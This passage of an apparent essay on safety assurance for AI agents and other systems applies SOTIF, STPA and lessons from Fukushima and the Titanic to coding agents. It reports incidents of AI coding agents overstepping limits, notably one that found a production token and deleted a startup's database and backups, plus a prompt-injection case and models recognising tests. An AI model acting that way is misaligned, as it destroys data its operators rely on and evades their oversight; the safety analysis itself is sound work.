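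*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea to situations that are rare in the data but not absent. It measures the share of real use that falls into states seen fewer than a chosen number of times. Pal and colleagues applied this measure to 1,674 short recordings from wrist sensors that detect activities such as walking and falling, and to the main diagnoses of 275 hospital admissions. With a threshold of five, the share was about 95% in both data sets. They take the agreement between two such different fields as evidence that poor coverage is a general property of machine learning in use.

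This conclusion is too strong, because the percentage depends on how finely the researchers divide the states. The sensor recordings cover 12 activities. If each activity counts as one state, at most 48 recordings, under 3% of the total, could belong to states seen fewer than five times. To reach 95%, Pal and colleagues must have divided the recordings into at least about 400 states, using finer distinctions in the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. They report the same effect in a public data set, where the percentage rose as they increased the number of states from 14 to 44 and then 78.

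The hospital result mostly reflects the small sample. The 95% figure means that only 14 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis that appeared at least five times. With so few admissions, a diagnosis must account for nearly 2% of them to appear five times.

Despite the paper's subtitle, its results do not come from Good's formula either. Pal and colleagues used the raw frequencies in their data, which give every unseen state a probability of zero, so their 95% figure leaves out unseen states. The figure also doesn't measure failure, since a model may do well in states it has rarely encountered.

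The underlying idea is still useful if the developer decides what counts as a state before looking at the results, and has a reason for the choice. "Writes an email" is too broad a category if the agent makes mistakes only in emails to courts. Pal and colleagues also suggest weighting states by the harm a failure would do. In their illustration, a fall counts five times as much as walking.

### Many rare hazards

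Developers usually respond to a failure in testing by fixing its cause and testing again. Koopman argues that this may barely improve safety if the danger comes from a very large number of rare hazards, which statisticians call a heavy tail.

If a car can meet 1,000 different hazards, each on average once in 100 billion miles, it will have a dangerous event about once every 100 million miles. A test of 100 million miles would include one such event on average, with a 37% chance of including none. If the engineers find one hazard and fix it completely, 999 remain, and the average distance between events grows from 100 million to 100.1 million miles.

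*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise every million miles. The first car has 100 kinds of surprise, so in a billion miles of testing it meets each kind about ten times, and the engineers may be able to fix them all. The second has 100,000 kinds and meets only 1% of them over the same distance. Fixing those raises the distance between surprises to 1.01 million miles. The rule of three applies equally to both cars because it counts events regardless of cause. But testing the second car mainly reveals that there is a problem and does little to solve it. Most of its hazards would remain in Area 3 of the SOTIF standard, which covers unknown hazardous scenarios.

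We need data to know whether real roads are like this, and Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on the slide. Hazards may share causes, in which case one fix could remove many of them. For example, a car that learns to recognise people in yellow clothing will cope better with both raincoats and construction vests. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) accepts that engineers can generalise from what they have seen to whole classes of unusual situations, but adds that the car also needs a way to detect when it has met a surprise.

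Koopman's more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, gives reasons to doubt that generalising will be enough. Many hazards are new combinations of ordinary things. A car's training data will include people, poles and stop signs, but the car must respond differently to a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign than to a construction worker holding a movable one. Retraining may also fail to correct the error. Koopman thinks the industry has in effect conceded that it cannot catch every rare case, because robotaxi companies rely on remote staff to help when a car cannot handle a situation.

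A developer can use Good's formula to judge whether testing has found most kinds of failure. If the estimated share of unseen kinds falls quickly towards zero as the sample grows, the developer is running out of new kinds to find. If it hardly falls after ten times as much testing, many rare kinds probably remain, and fixing them one at a time will not make the product safe soon.

### Very low failure rates and positive trust balance

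Aviation engineers met these limits long before carmakers did. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complains that a well-known calculation of test mileage for driverless cars ignores earlier aerospace work by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) considers software that must fail no more than about once in a billion hours, as aviation authorities require of some flight-control functions. Showing this would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure by the rule of three, which is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running at once.

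Littlewood and Strigini also showed that if an assessor has no other evidence, ten years without a failure give only an even chance of another ten. Other evidence, such as careful design and experience with similar software, can raise that chance, but they doubted that it could justify a figure as extreme as one in a billion.

Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, accept that testing alone cannot show that a self-driving car is safe before it is deployed, and ask how a company could deploy responsibly anyway. Only large-scale use would provide enough evidence, but the company needs that evidence to justify large-scale use. They give the example of a company that runs 10 billion miles of simulation based on 100 million miles of recorded driving, and then drives 10 million miles on real roads. The recordings would miss more than a third of the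 hazards that occur on average once every 100 million miles, and the simulations would omit them too unless somebody thought to add them.

Like UL 4600, their approach allows uncertainty at launch and relies on field monitoring to reduce it, but the company must still have good reason to expect the cars to be safe. Before launch, it must test as much as is practicable and follow established engineering standards. Afterwards, it must correct the causes of near misses without waiting for people to die. All of this depends on a strong safety culture, which includes not lowering the initial standards on the grounds that later updates will fix the problems.

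This is more honest than claiming a certainty that nobody has, but other road users bear the risk while the company learns, and outsiders cannot easily judge its safety culture. The approach also works best when near misses are much more common than accidents. If an AI agent's first serious error deletes a company's records, the developer gets no warning from earlier near misses. A fallback can help by catching such an error in time, which turns it into a near miss the developer can learn from.

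### What a proof adds

Unlike a test, a mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. In formal verification, programmers state a property precisely and prove that the code has it for every permitted input. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that formal verification suits language models well because it does not matter if a model writes nonsense. The checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model has to try again.

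In October 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. The announcement, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), gives the example of a proof that test programs built from one library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, as long as they run in a single thread.

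Within those limits, the proof covers every input, including rare and strange ones, so its guarantee is far stronger than any test result and the rule of three does not apply. But the proof does not cover larger inputs or programs with several threads, and a program with no memory errors can still calculate the wrong answer. A company that advertised such a library as "proven safe" would be claiming to rule out many more failures than Claude's proof does.

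Developers can prove the wrong property. Suppose a company proves that its payment software will never let an AI agent spend more than $1,000 in one transaction. The proof would be correct even if the agent made 500 payments of $900. Kleppmann notes that when proofs become easy to produce, the difficult part is specifying the right property.

A proof establishes only the formal statement that was proved, so someone must check that this statement matches the intended claim. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a team of AI agents produced a machine-checked proof of the theorem in just under two weeks. A separate program then confirmed that the statement they had proved matched the one in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. This comparison was possible because mathematicians agree on how to state the theorem. There is no agreed formal statement of "gives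 sound medical advice" or "recognises every pedestrian", so a proof about a large language model or a camera system cannot yet establish such a property.

Proof is therefore often more useful for the software around an AI model than for the model itself. Koopman recommends pairing a complex, untrusted "doer" with a simple "checker" that is entirely responsible for safety. In the payment example, the language model is the doer, and the software that enforces a daily spending limit is the checker. The company can prove that the checker never approves a payment that would exceed the limit, whatever the model requests. This limits the daily loss even from a cause nobody foresaw, provided the agent has no other way to spend money.

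### An absolute claim that researchers measured

Makers of legal research software have made claims about their products that outsiders could test. Language models often hallucinate, or make up false information, and several lawyers have submitted briefs citing cases that did not exist. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that the company's method "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Both companies use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software looks up relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the question.

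In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these products with 202 legal questions in spring 2024. They publicly registered the questions beforehand so that they could not choose them to suit the results. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or recent changes in the law, 30 were about simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers graded the answers by hand. Another grader independently graded a sample of 48 answers and agreed with the original grades 85% of the time.

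An answer counted as a hallucination if it said something false or cited a source that did not support it. By this definition, Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one question in six. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated on one in three, partly because its answers were longer and so had more room for error. All three did better than GPT-4, which had no access to legal documents.

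The wording of the LexisNexis claim makes it hard to refute. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it cited a real case by another judge. The citation linked to a genuine document, so in a narrow sense it was free of hallucination. The researchers argue that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question would also meet that standard.

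LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reported criticism that the first version of the study compared LexisNexis's general research tool with a more limited Thomson Reuters product. Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to its general tool, which hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of LexisNexis's, according to LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024).

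The questions were not a random sample of lawyers' work, so the true error rate in daily use could be lower or higher. Even so, a single clear counterexample refutes an absolute claim. If the tools had answered all 202 questions correctly, the rule of three would still have allowed an error rate of 1.5%.

These figures are now old. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the companies released newer products, CoCounsel and Protégé, in 2025. That October, the testing company Vals AI published a comparison on 210 questions. AI products were right about 80% of the time and lawyers 71%. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reported that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part. The result suggests that a tool can be more accurate than the people it assists and still be wrong about one time in five.

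In a study published in August 2026, Das and colleagues tested purpose-built research systems on 317 questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. The best system made at least one unsupported claim in 8% of its answers on the civil code and 20% on data protection. The worst did so in nearly half. These figures are rough. A stricter count, of only the claims that contradict the evidence, gives 17% for the best system on the civil code, though it should be no higher than the broader count of 8%.

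*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the matters, somebody cited a real authority for a point it did not support. These counts show that the problem persists, but not that the tools are getting worse, since more lawyers now use them and more people look for errors. In one recent case, the person who wrote the filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

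Demir also tested whether models detect that the right answer is missing. In 1,670 of 5,314 multiple-choice questions about court rulings, he replaced the correct ruling with a similar one and made "none of these" the right choice. Six general language models chose a ruling in 38% to 86% of these cases. The most cautious model, a type that assigns a probability to each option, did so in 30%. But it also declined to answer 26% of the questions that did have a correct ruling. A lawyer who relies on the software to flag when a manual search is necessary would often get no warning.

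### The chance that the argument is wrong

Every figure so far is subject to what Burton and McDermid call assurance uncertainty, the chance that the reasoning behind it is mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

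A developer's estimate is only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose the developer claims a risk of one in a billion a year, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 100 a year if it were. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes about one in a billion to the overall risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000. The overall risk is therefore about 1 in 100,000 a year, about 10,000 times the developer's figure. If the developer instead claimed that the catastrophe was impossible, the total would barely change, because only the one in a billion would be removed.

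The inputs are guesses, and Ord and colleagues acknowledge that accurate values are rarely available. Their example assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and a 1 in 1,000 risk if it is, which gives a total of about one in a million. But a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospitals make dosing errors in about 1% to 2% of cases, even though lives are at stake. A search routine in the standard Java libraries contained a bug for nine years before anyone found it.

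A flaw could mean that the true risk is either lower or higher than claimed, but a claim of one in a billion leaves almost no room for the risk to be lower and a great deal for it to be higher. The correction also matters only when the stakes are high. An additional one in a million chance of a billion deaths would justify much more analysis than the same chance of a house fire, which would not justify much.

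If a second, independent argument also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both will be flawed only one time in a million, and the total risk falls to about 1 in 90 million. But if both arguments rely on the same test data, they are not truly independent, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the data are misleading is enough to bring the total risk back up to about one in a million.

A fallback reduces the harm that follows if the developer's safety argument is wrong. In the original example, the overall risk would stay at about 1 in 100,000 even if the developer improved its claim from one in a billion to one in a trillion. A fallback that worked nine times out of ten would reduce that risk to about one in a million, as long as the flaw in the argument did not also disable the fallback.

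## Applying SOTIF to frontier AI

ISO 21448 covers only road vehicles, but its central idea, that a system can be dangerous without a fault, also applies to AI agents. An agent that deletes the wrong database may be working exactly as built. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) traces the problem to developers taking language models first built to generate open-ended text and putting them in charge of workflows that need predictable behaviour and a consistent record of what has happened.

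Published work that combines SOTIF with language models mostly uses the models as tools. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), AI agents design layouts for a simulator. If a layout makes the navigation software break a safety limit, the agents flag it as an Area 3 (unknown hazardous) scenario. *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) uses a language model to derive safety requirements from texts that include ISO 21448. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) comes closer, with a safety argument for language models inside vehicles. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier et al., 2023) extends SOTIF's idea of intended functionality to AI in general, but its worked case is a power grid. None of these papers applies SOTIF term by term to a language-model agent, so the translation below is new reasoning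 that nobody has tried in practice.

### The terms applied to a coding agent

On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. Gizmochina reports that the agent was working in a test environment when it found a mismatch in account credentials. Instead of asking, it searched the code, found an API token (a password for programs) in a separate file, and used it to delete a storage volume in the live system. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the backups were on the same volume, and that the hosting company, Railway, let a single command delete everything without confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups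 in 9 Seconds* (2026).

Suppose another company runs a booking service and uses a similar agent to fix bugs and deploy the fixes to production. The SOTIF terms would translate as follows:

| SOTIF term | Coding agent |
|---|---|
| Intended functionality | Fix the reported bug and deploy the fix without losing or exposing data |
| Operational design domain | One code repository with its test and production systems, a set list of commands, one model version, an engineer on duty |
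| Triggering condition | A password fails in the test system while a token for production lies in another file |
| Insufficiency of specification | No rule says what the agent should do when a password fails |
| Performance insufficiency | The model guesses which system a command will affect |
| Hazardous behaviour | The agent sends a command that deletes or exposes production data |
| Acceptance criterion | At most one permanent loss of production data per 100,000 tasks |
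| Validation target | 300,000 test tasks without such a loss |
| Field monitoring | Counts of deletions, recoveries and human interventions for each model version |

The model version belongs in the operational design domain because, under ISO's definition, the domain covers the system's own condition, such as its computing capabilities, as well as its surroundings.

ISO also distinguishes an insufficiency that causes hazardous behaviour by itself from one that does so only in combination with others. The PocketOS outage resulted from a combination. The agent's guess would have done no damage in production if the token had worked only in the test system, and the outage would probably have been much shorter if the backups had been stored elsewhere. A company can therefore prevent or limit this kind of damage without improving the model.

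SOTIF's definition of harm needs to be wider for frontier AI. Gallina, in *Safety of the Intended Functionality*, notes that people usually take harm in SOTIF to mean physical harm, and argues for including mental harm. Under the usual reading, a company losing all its bookings would not count as harm. UL 4600's broader concept of loss suits this case better.

### Setting and testing the criterion

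The acceptance criterion in the table comes from one of the standard's rationales, that a new system should be at least as good as what it replaces. Suppose the company's engineers carry out 20,000 production tasks a year and permanently lose data once every five years, or once per 100,000 tasks. By the standard's formula, the agent would have to complete about three times as many tasks, or 300,000, without a loss to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. This would take 15 years at the company's normal rate of work. The company could run the tasks faster on a copy of its systems, but it would struggle to invent 300,000 realistic, independent tasks.

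A good fallback makes the target easier to reach. If staff can restore deleted data from backups 99 times out of 100, only one deletion in 100 becomes a permanent loss, so the agent can delete data as often as once per 1,000 tasks and still meet the target. To show each rate with 95% confidence, the company needs about 3,000 tasks without a deletion, which is eight weeks of normal work, and about 300 restorations without a failure. It can then be at least 90% confident that both rates hold.

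This calculation works only if whatever makes the agent delete the data leaves the backups intact. At PocketOS, one command destroyed the data and the backups, so the chance of restoring from those backups was zero, even if they would have worked in a drill. ISO 21448 gives little help with dividing a criterion among components in this way. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes the standard for recommending this division for Level 3 and above while being vague about how to do it.

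*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general method that divides an agent's protections into three layers. The first checks the plan against the user's intentions and policies, the second checks the state of the world before the agent acts, and the third checks the actions as they happen. The probability that the whole system is safe is the probability that the first layer holds, multiplied by the probability that each later layer holds given that the earlier ones did. The paper acknowledges that estimating these probabilities is an open problem because an agent's steps are not independent. For example, an agent that has mistaken the production system for the test system will probably carry that mistake into its next commands.

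Once the agent is in use, the company can monitor it by counting the deletions that staff reverse. If the agent deletes production data once in 250 tasks, it is at four times the limit, and the company can find this out before it permanently loses any data. Public data are less useful. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker, but a count of accidents gives no failure rate without the total number of tasks. Cyera also sells protection against such damage, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

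### An override requirement from Area 3

The company cannot list the agent's Area 3 scenarios, but it can still work out what protection it needs by starting from the loss instead of the cause.

1. Nobody knows the triggering condition, so the protection cannot depend on recognising it. It has to respond to the effect, which is an action that the company cannot undo, such as deleting stored records or sending customer data to an outsider.
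2. The agent may not detect the problem either. At PocketOS it described its mistake only afterwards. The protection therefore has to be outside the agent and use passwords that the agent cannot obtain. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, similarly want separate software to intercept each of an agent's commands before it runs.
3. A person cannot react in nine seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes another alleged case, in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted more than 450 files a second. An engineer who needs five minutes to read an alert would be too late both times, so the action has to wait for the engineer.
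4. An engineer who must approve every command will soon approve them without reading, an effect that Doshi and colleagues call habituation. The company should let reversible actions run freely. If one task in 200 includes an irreversible action, its engineers will receive about two requests a week.
5. A list of irreversible commands would omit those that nobody thought of. The company should instead list the commands it knows to be reversible and hold all others, even though this produces some unnecessary requests.

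The override must therefore be a system the agent cannot alter. It must hold every action not known to be reversible until an engineer approves it, and must let the engineer cancel the action and take over the task. If no engineer responds, the system must keep blocking the action.

### An egress requirement from Area 3

The override can also fail. A tired engineer may approve a harmful command, or a command on the reversible list may do something unexpected. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes a cause that few people would have listed as a hazard. A junction is a folder that links to another folder, so deleting what look like temporary files can delete valuable ones elsewhere. If the override fails, the company needs a way to keep operating that does not depend on anything the agent may have damaged.

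For a booking service, that means keeping a copy of the data and a working version of the software outside the agent's reach. PocketOS shows that an agent's reach can extend well beyond its assigned task, to everything it could open with any password it might find.

The company also has to be able to use the copy without the agent's help, and preferably without waiting for a supplier. In another case, a Claude Code agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, which runs a course platform. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours, after the owner, Grigorev, upgraded to faster customer support. He then added backups in more places, daily restore tests and deletion protection, none of which changed the agent.

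The company needs older backups as well as recent ones. An unknown hazard may corrupt records for weeks before anyone notices, and by then the newest backups will contain the same errors.

The egress requirement is therefore that the company must keep copies of its data from the past hour, day and month where the agent can't change them with any password it can get. Staff must be able to restore the service from any of these copies within, say, four hours, without using the agent. The exact times depend on how long the business can manage without its data.

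Both requirements would apply to the PocketOS deletion, although neither mentions a failed password. But a backup cannot retract customer data that the agent has published, so the company depends on the override to protect against that loss.

### Where the translation fails

**Unbounded domain.** ISO allows a Level 5 car an unlimited operational design domain, but the car still only drives. A general-purpose model can write code, give medical advice or negotiate by email. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that without a defined domain, the risk of such a model is intractable to evaluate because it has so many possible uses. Khlaaf compares this to aviation, where authorities approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle for every purpose. Even a coding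 agent may have a very wide scope. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) classes Claude Code as general-purpose because it can edit files, run commands and use the internet.

The fix is to restrict the domain for each deployment and, as Khlaaf recommends, assess the risk of each intended use separately. Telling the model to stay in its role is not enough. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested 20 open-weight models in 21 narrow roles each and found that they often failed to refuse requests outside those roles. Newer models may do better, but a permission system protects the company even if they do not. Bensalem and colleagues suggest specifying how independently the agent may work, which tools it may use, and how long it may run before a checkpoint.

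Such limits are easier to apply to what the agent does than to what it reads. A bug report, log file or web page can contain any text, so even a narrow deployment cannot exclude most triggering conditions and can only limit the losses they cause.

**Attack and abuse.** An attacker can also write the text that an AI agent reads. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on GitHub in which planted instructions made an agent read private files and publish their contents. ISO 21448 excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse. Its statistics would not work for them anyway, because they rely on rare triggers staying rare, and an attacker who finds a trigger that works can use it repeatedly.

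The company therefore needs a separate security analysis, which assumes that the worst possible input will arrive. Khlaaf points out that safety analysis protects the world from the system, while security analysis protects the system from the world, and suggests treating attacks as one kind of hazard within a larger safety assessment. The override requirement still helps because it applies regardless of what caused the action. But the security analysis also has to consider whether an attacker could deceive the approving engineer or steal their password.

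**Short-lived models.** Three months after the PocketOS deletion, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, had mistaken a production system for a test system. Backups saved only part of the data. A company that had tested its agent with Opus 4.6 could not have relied on those results for Opus 5.

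Re-validating at each model change would fix this, but it would be slow. In the booking example, 3,000 tasks take eight weeks at the normal rate, a large part of the time before the next model arrives. The company would also have to run them on a copy of its systems and keep the old model until the new one passed. The 300 restorations remain valid because they do not involve the model, though someone should check that the new model cannot reach the backups by a route the old one never tried.

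Some models show signs of recognising when they are being tested, which weakens their good behaviour in tests as evidence of how they will behave in use. The company should therefore rely more on fallbacks that it can test without the model. For example, it can send deletion commands directly to the system meant to hold them back and check whether any get through.

A car that cannot continue its trip can usually reach a minimal risk condition by stopping at the roadside. Software agents have no agreed equivalent, and stopping one may do damage. For example, an agent stopped halfway through reorganising a database may leave half the records in the old format and half in the new. Bensalem and colleagues include a minimal risk condition in their design, but their running example is a service robot that brings people water, which can often reach that condition by standing still.

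Defining a minimal risk condition for each deployment would fix this. For the booking service, the agent would lose its permission to change anything, the database would cancel any unfinished group of changes, and the last working version of the service would keep running. An engineer would receive a record of the agent's actions, because cancelling database changes does not undo emails or payments. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of agents that run computer networks, also concludes that reliability depends critically on the controls around the model, including independent checks and the ability to reverse actions.

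### Other standards and methods

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the two vehicle safety standards to components that use AI. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* works through an example based on a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads. It starts by requiring the car to use several kinds of sensor to confirm that it is on such a road. It then derives more precise requirements from the properties the AI should have, an analysis of what could go wrong, and known weaknesses of the sensors. One of these requires the software to calculate its confidence at least five times a second and, if this falls below 0.80, to alert the driver and begin to slow the car within a tenth of a second.

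A coding agent could use a similar check on whether a command will affect production. ISO/PAS 8800 also requires any modified AI system to be approved again before it goes back into operation, a rule that short-lived models need. Other parts of the standard are harder to apply. It emphasises a traceable link between each safety requirement and the data used for the AI system, but a company that rents a language model seldom has access to its training data.

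UL 4600 is easier to adapt, since it counts property damage and allows for uncertainty at launch. It also covers more than cars. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) lists the 2023 third edition as a standard for evaluating "autonomous products". The company would still have to write the safety case itself, including the argument that the agent can't reach the company's backups.

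System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe control actions, meaning commands that lead to harm in a particular context. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them, diagram who or what controls each process, identify how each control action could be unsafe, and work out why that might happen. An action can be unsafe if it is missing, wrong, or given at the wrong time, or if it lasts too long or not long enough.

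We can apply this to an engineer responsible for revoking the agent's access to production. The engineer may never revoke it, may revoke it in the middle of a database change or too late to stop a nine-second deletion, or may restore it before anyone has found the cause. Examining these cases exposes weaknesses in the fallback that a test of the model would miss. It can also take little staff time. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that, if fixed, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

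STPA does not produce a failure rate, so it cannot show that an agent meets an acceptance criterion. It also depends on the accuracy of the diagram, which will not include a forgotten token. Doshi and colleagues try to make the results enforceable by turning them into formal rules about which data may go where. They tested the idea on a mathematical model of a calendar agent that might reveal a medical appointment to coworkers. An automatic search quickly found ways for private data to leak without the rules, but found none within its limits when the rules were applied. They had not yet built the software that would enforce the rules on a real agent.

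Frontier laboratories' safety frameworks begin with named threats, set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and commit the company to certain protections once a model reaches them. Mylius found that the frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways to identify hazards, but describe no systematic method. A developer can reasonably concentrate on a few potentially catastrophic threats, and Mylius recommends using STPA to check for hazards that those threats leave out. But a developer cannot know where each deployer keeps its tokens and backups, so deployers have to analyse the resulting hazards themselves.

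## How confident safety claims weaken fallbacks

A deployer that has analysed the hazards of an AI system still has to pay for the fallbacks, and a confident safety claim gives it reasons not to. Accidents in other industries show five ways this happens. Analysts drop a hazard, so nobody has to protect against it. Designers remove an independent protection because it seems redundant. An organisation avoids preparing for an accident because preparing would mean admitting the danger. The people who write the safety argument treat it as paperwork. Operators stop watching a system they expect to work.

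### Hazards dropped from the analysis

We can estimate what a fallback is worth per year as

value = r × H

where r is the number of times a year that the main system fails and H is the harm the fallback averts each time. Suppose a fallback costs $50,000 a year and would avert $10 million of damage per failure.

| Claimed failure rate | Value of the fallback per year |
|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | $1,000,000 |
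| Once in 200 years | $50,000 |
| Once in a million years | $10 |
| Never | $0 |

A claim that the system never fails sets r to zero, which makes every fallback look worthless, however little it costs and however much harm it would prevent. But the deployer only needs to decide whether it is confident that the system fails less than once in 200 years, not to know r exactly. The developer's claim seldom settles that question, because the chance that the argument behind the claim is flawed can be much larger than the claimed risk of failure.

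The best-documented case is the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and a tsunami then flooded its emergency generators. Without power, the staff could not keep the reactors cool, and three cores were badly damaged.

Japanese regulators had considered losses of all mains and generator power, but only ones lasting up to about 30 minutes. According to *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter of the government-appointed inquiry's report, officials reviewing this limit in the early 1990s asked power companies to explain in writing why nobody needed to consider longer blackouts. Kansai Electric replied that it could not firmly establish a basis for the 30 minutes. TEPCO, which owned Fukushima Daiichi, replied that the limit was acceptable as long as safety margins did not shrink. The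 reviewers concluded that Japan's power supplies were highly reliable, without discussing blackouts caused by events outside the plant.

*The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), by a separate commission set up by Japan's parliament (NAIIC), treated the request as evidence of collusion. The government inquiry accepted that the reviewers may have reached their own judgement, but still called the request inappropriate for a regulator.

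A longer time limit alone would not have saved the plant. The reviewers found that Fukushima-type reactors could in practice last more than eight hours on batteries, which satisfied the American rule. But the tsunami destroyed the battery supply of three units along with their generators. This was a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several protections. The reviewers had little chance of foreseeing it because they had left out external events.

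Even a very low estimated probability of failure can justify a fallback if the potential harm is large enough. TEPCO estimated that the chance of a tsunami exceeding the plant's design limit was about 1 in 10,000 a year, and concluded that the risk was not high. If every such tsunami caused an accident costing $200 billion, the expected loss would be $20 million a year. Mobile pumps and generators that halved that loss would be worth $10 million a year.

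American plants already had plans for such equipment. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US nuclear regulator ordered them to prepare to keep reactors cool even if an explosion or fire destroyed a large part of the site. In Japan, the regulator NISA decided in 2010 that plants did not have to allow for aircraft crashes, because the probability of a crash at each plant was below 1 in 10 million a year. Nils Diaz, a former head of the US regulator, later said that the American measures would have mitigated the events at Fukushima, and NAIIC agreed that they might have prevented the accident. Japan lacked these measures partly because of the probability cut-off, but also because the Americans had kept the details secret and NISA was working slowly on its own plan for aircraft attacks.

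Shunsuke Kondo, who chaired Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, defended cut-offs when he spoke to the government inquiry. He said that for any worst case a critic proposes, somebody can think of a worse one, so engineers need a rule for when to stop. This is true, but a cut-off applied to each hazard separately can hide a large total. If a plant has 300 independent hazards, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million a year, the chance that at least one of them occurs is about 1 in 33,000 a year. For a country with 50 such plants, it is about 1 in 670. This total leaves out hazards that nobody has identified.

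The inquiry's *Final Report on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations* (Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, 2012) took a different view from Kondo's. It recommended preparing for a disaster that could do serious damage over a broad area "regardless of its probability of occurrence". Both views are reasonable if they apply to different measures. A sea wall protects only against floods, so its height has to depend on how probable floods are. A mobile pump can cool a reactor whatever cut off the power, so the case for buying one does not depend on the probability of any single cause.

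### The Titanic's lifeboats

The British inquiry of 1912, led by Lord Mersey, traced the Titanic's shortage of lifeboats to shipping regulations, although people often blame its owners' belief that it was unsinkable. The ship carried about 2,200 people on its only voyage and had lifeboat places for 1,178, which was more than the law required. The Board of Trade, which regulated British shipping, set the number of boats by a ship's tonnage. Its table dated from 1894 and ended at "10,000 tons and upwards", so it required no more boats for a ship of 46,000 tons than for one of 10,000.

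Confidence in modern ships played a part, mainly at the regulator. Sir Alfred Chalmers, a former adviser to the Board, told the inquiry that he had not extended the table because large liners had an excellent safety record and better watertight compartments were making them stronger. He also thought that a crew could not handle many more boats quickly. The rules even let a ship with good enough compartments carry fewer of the additional boats that the Board otherwise required. The Titanic's owners could therefore carry too few boats without believing the ship was unsinkable, because they were following a rule that officials had left unchanged when large ships seemed safe.

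### Protections removed as redundant

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries.

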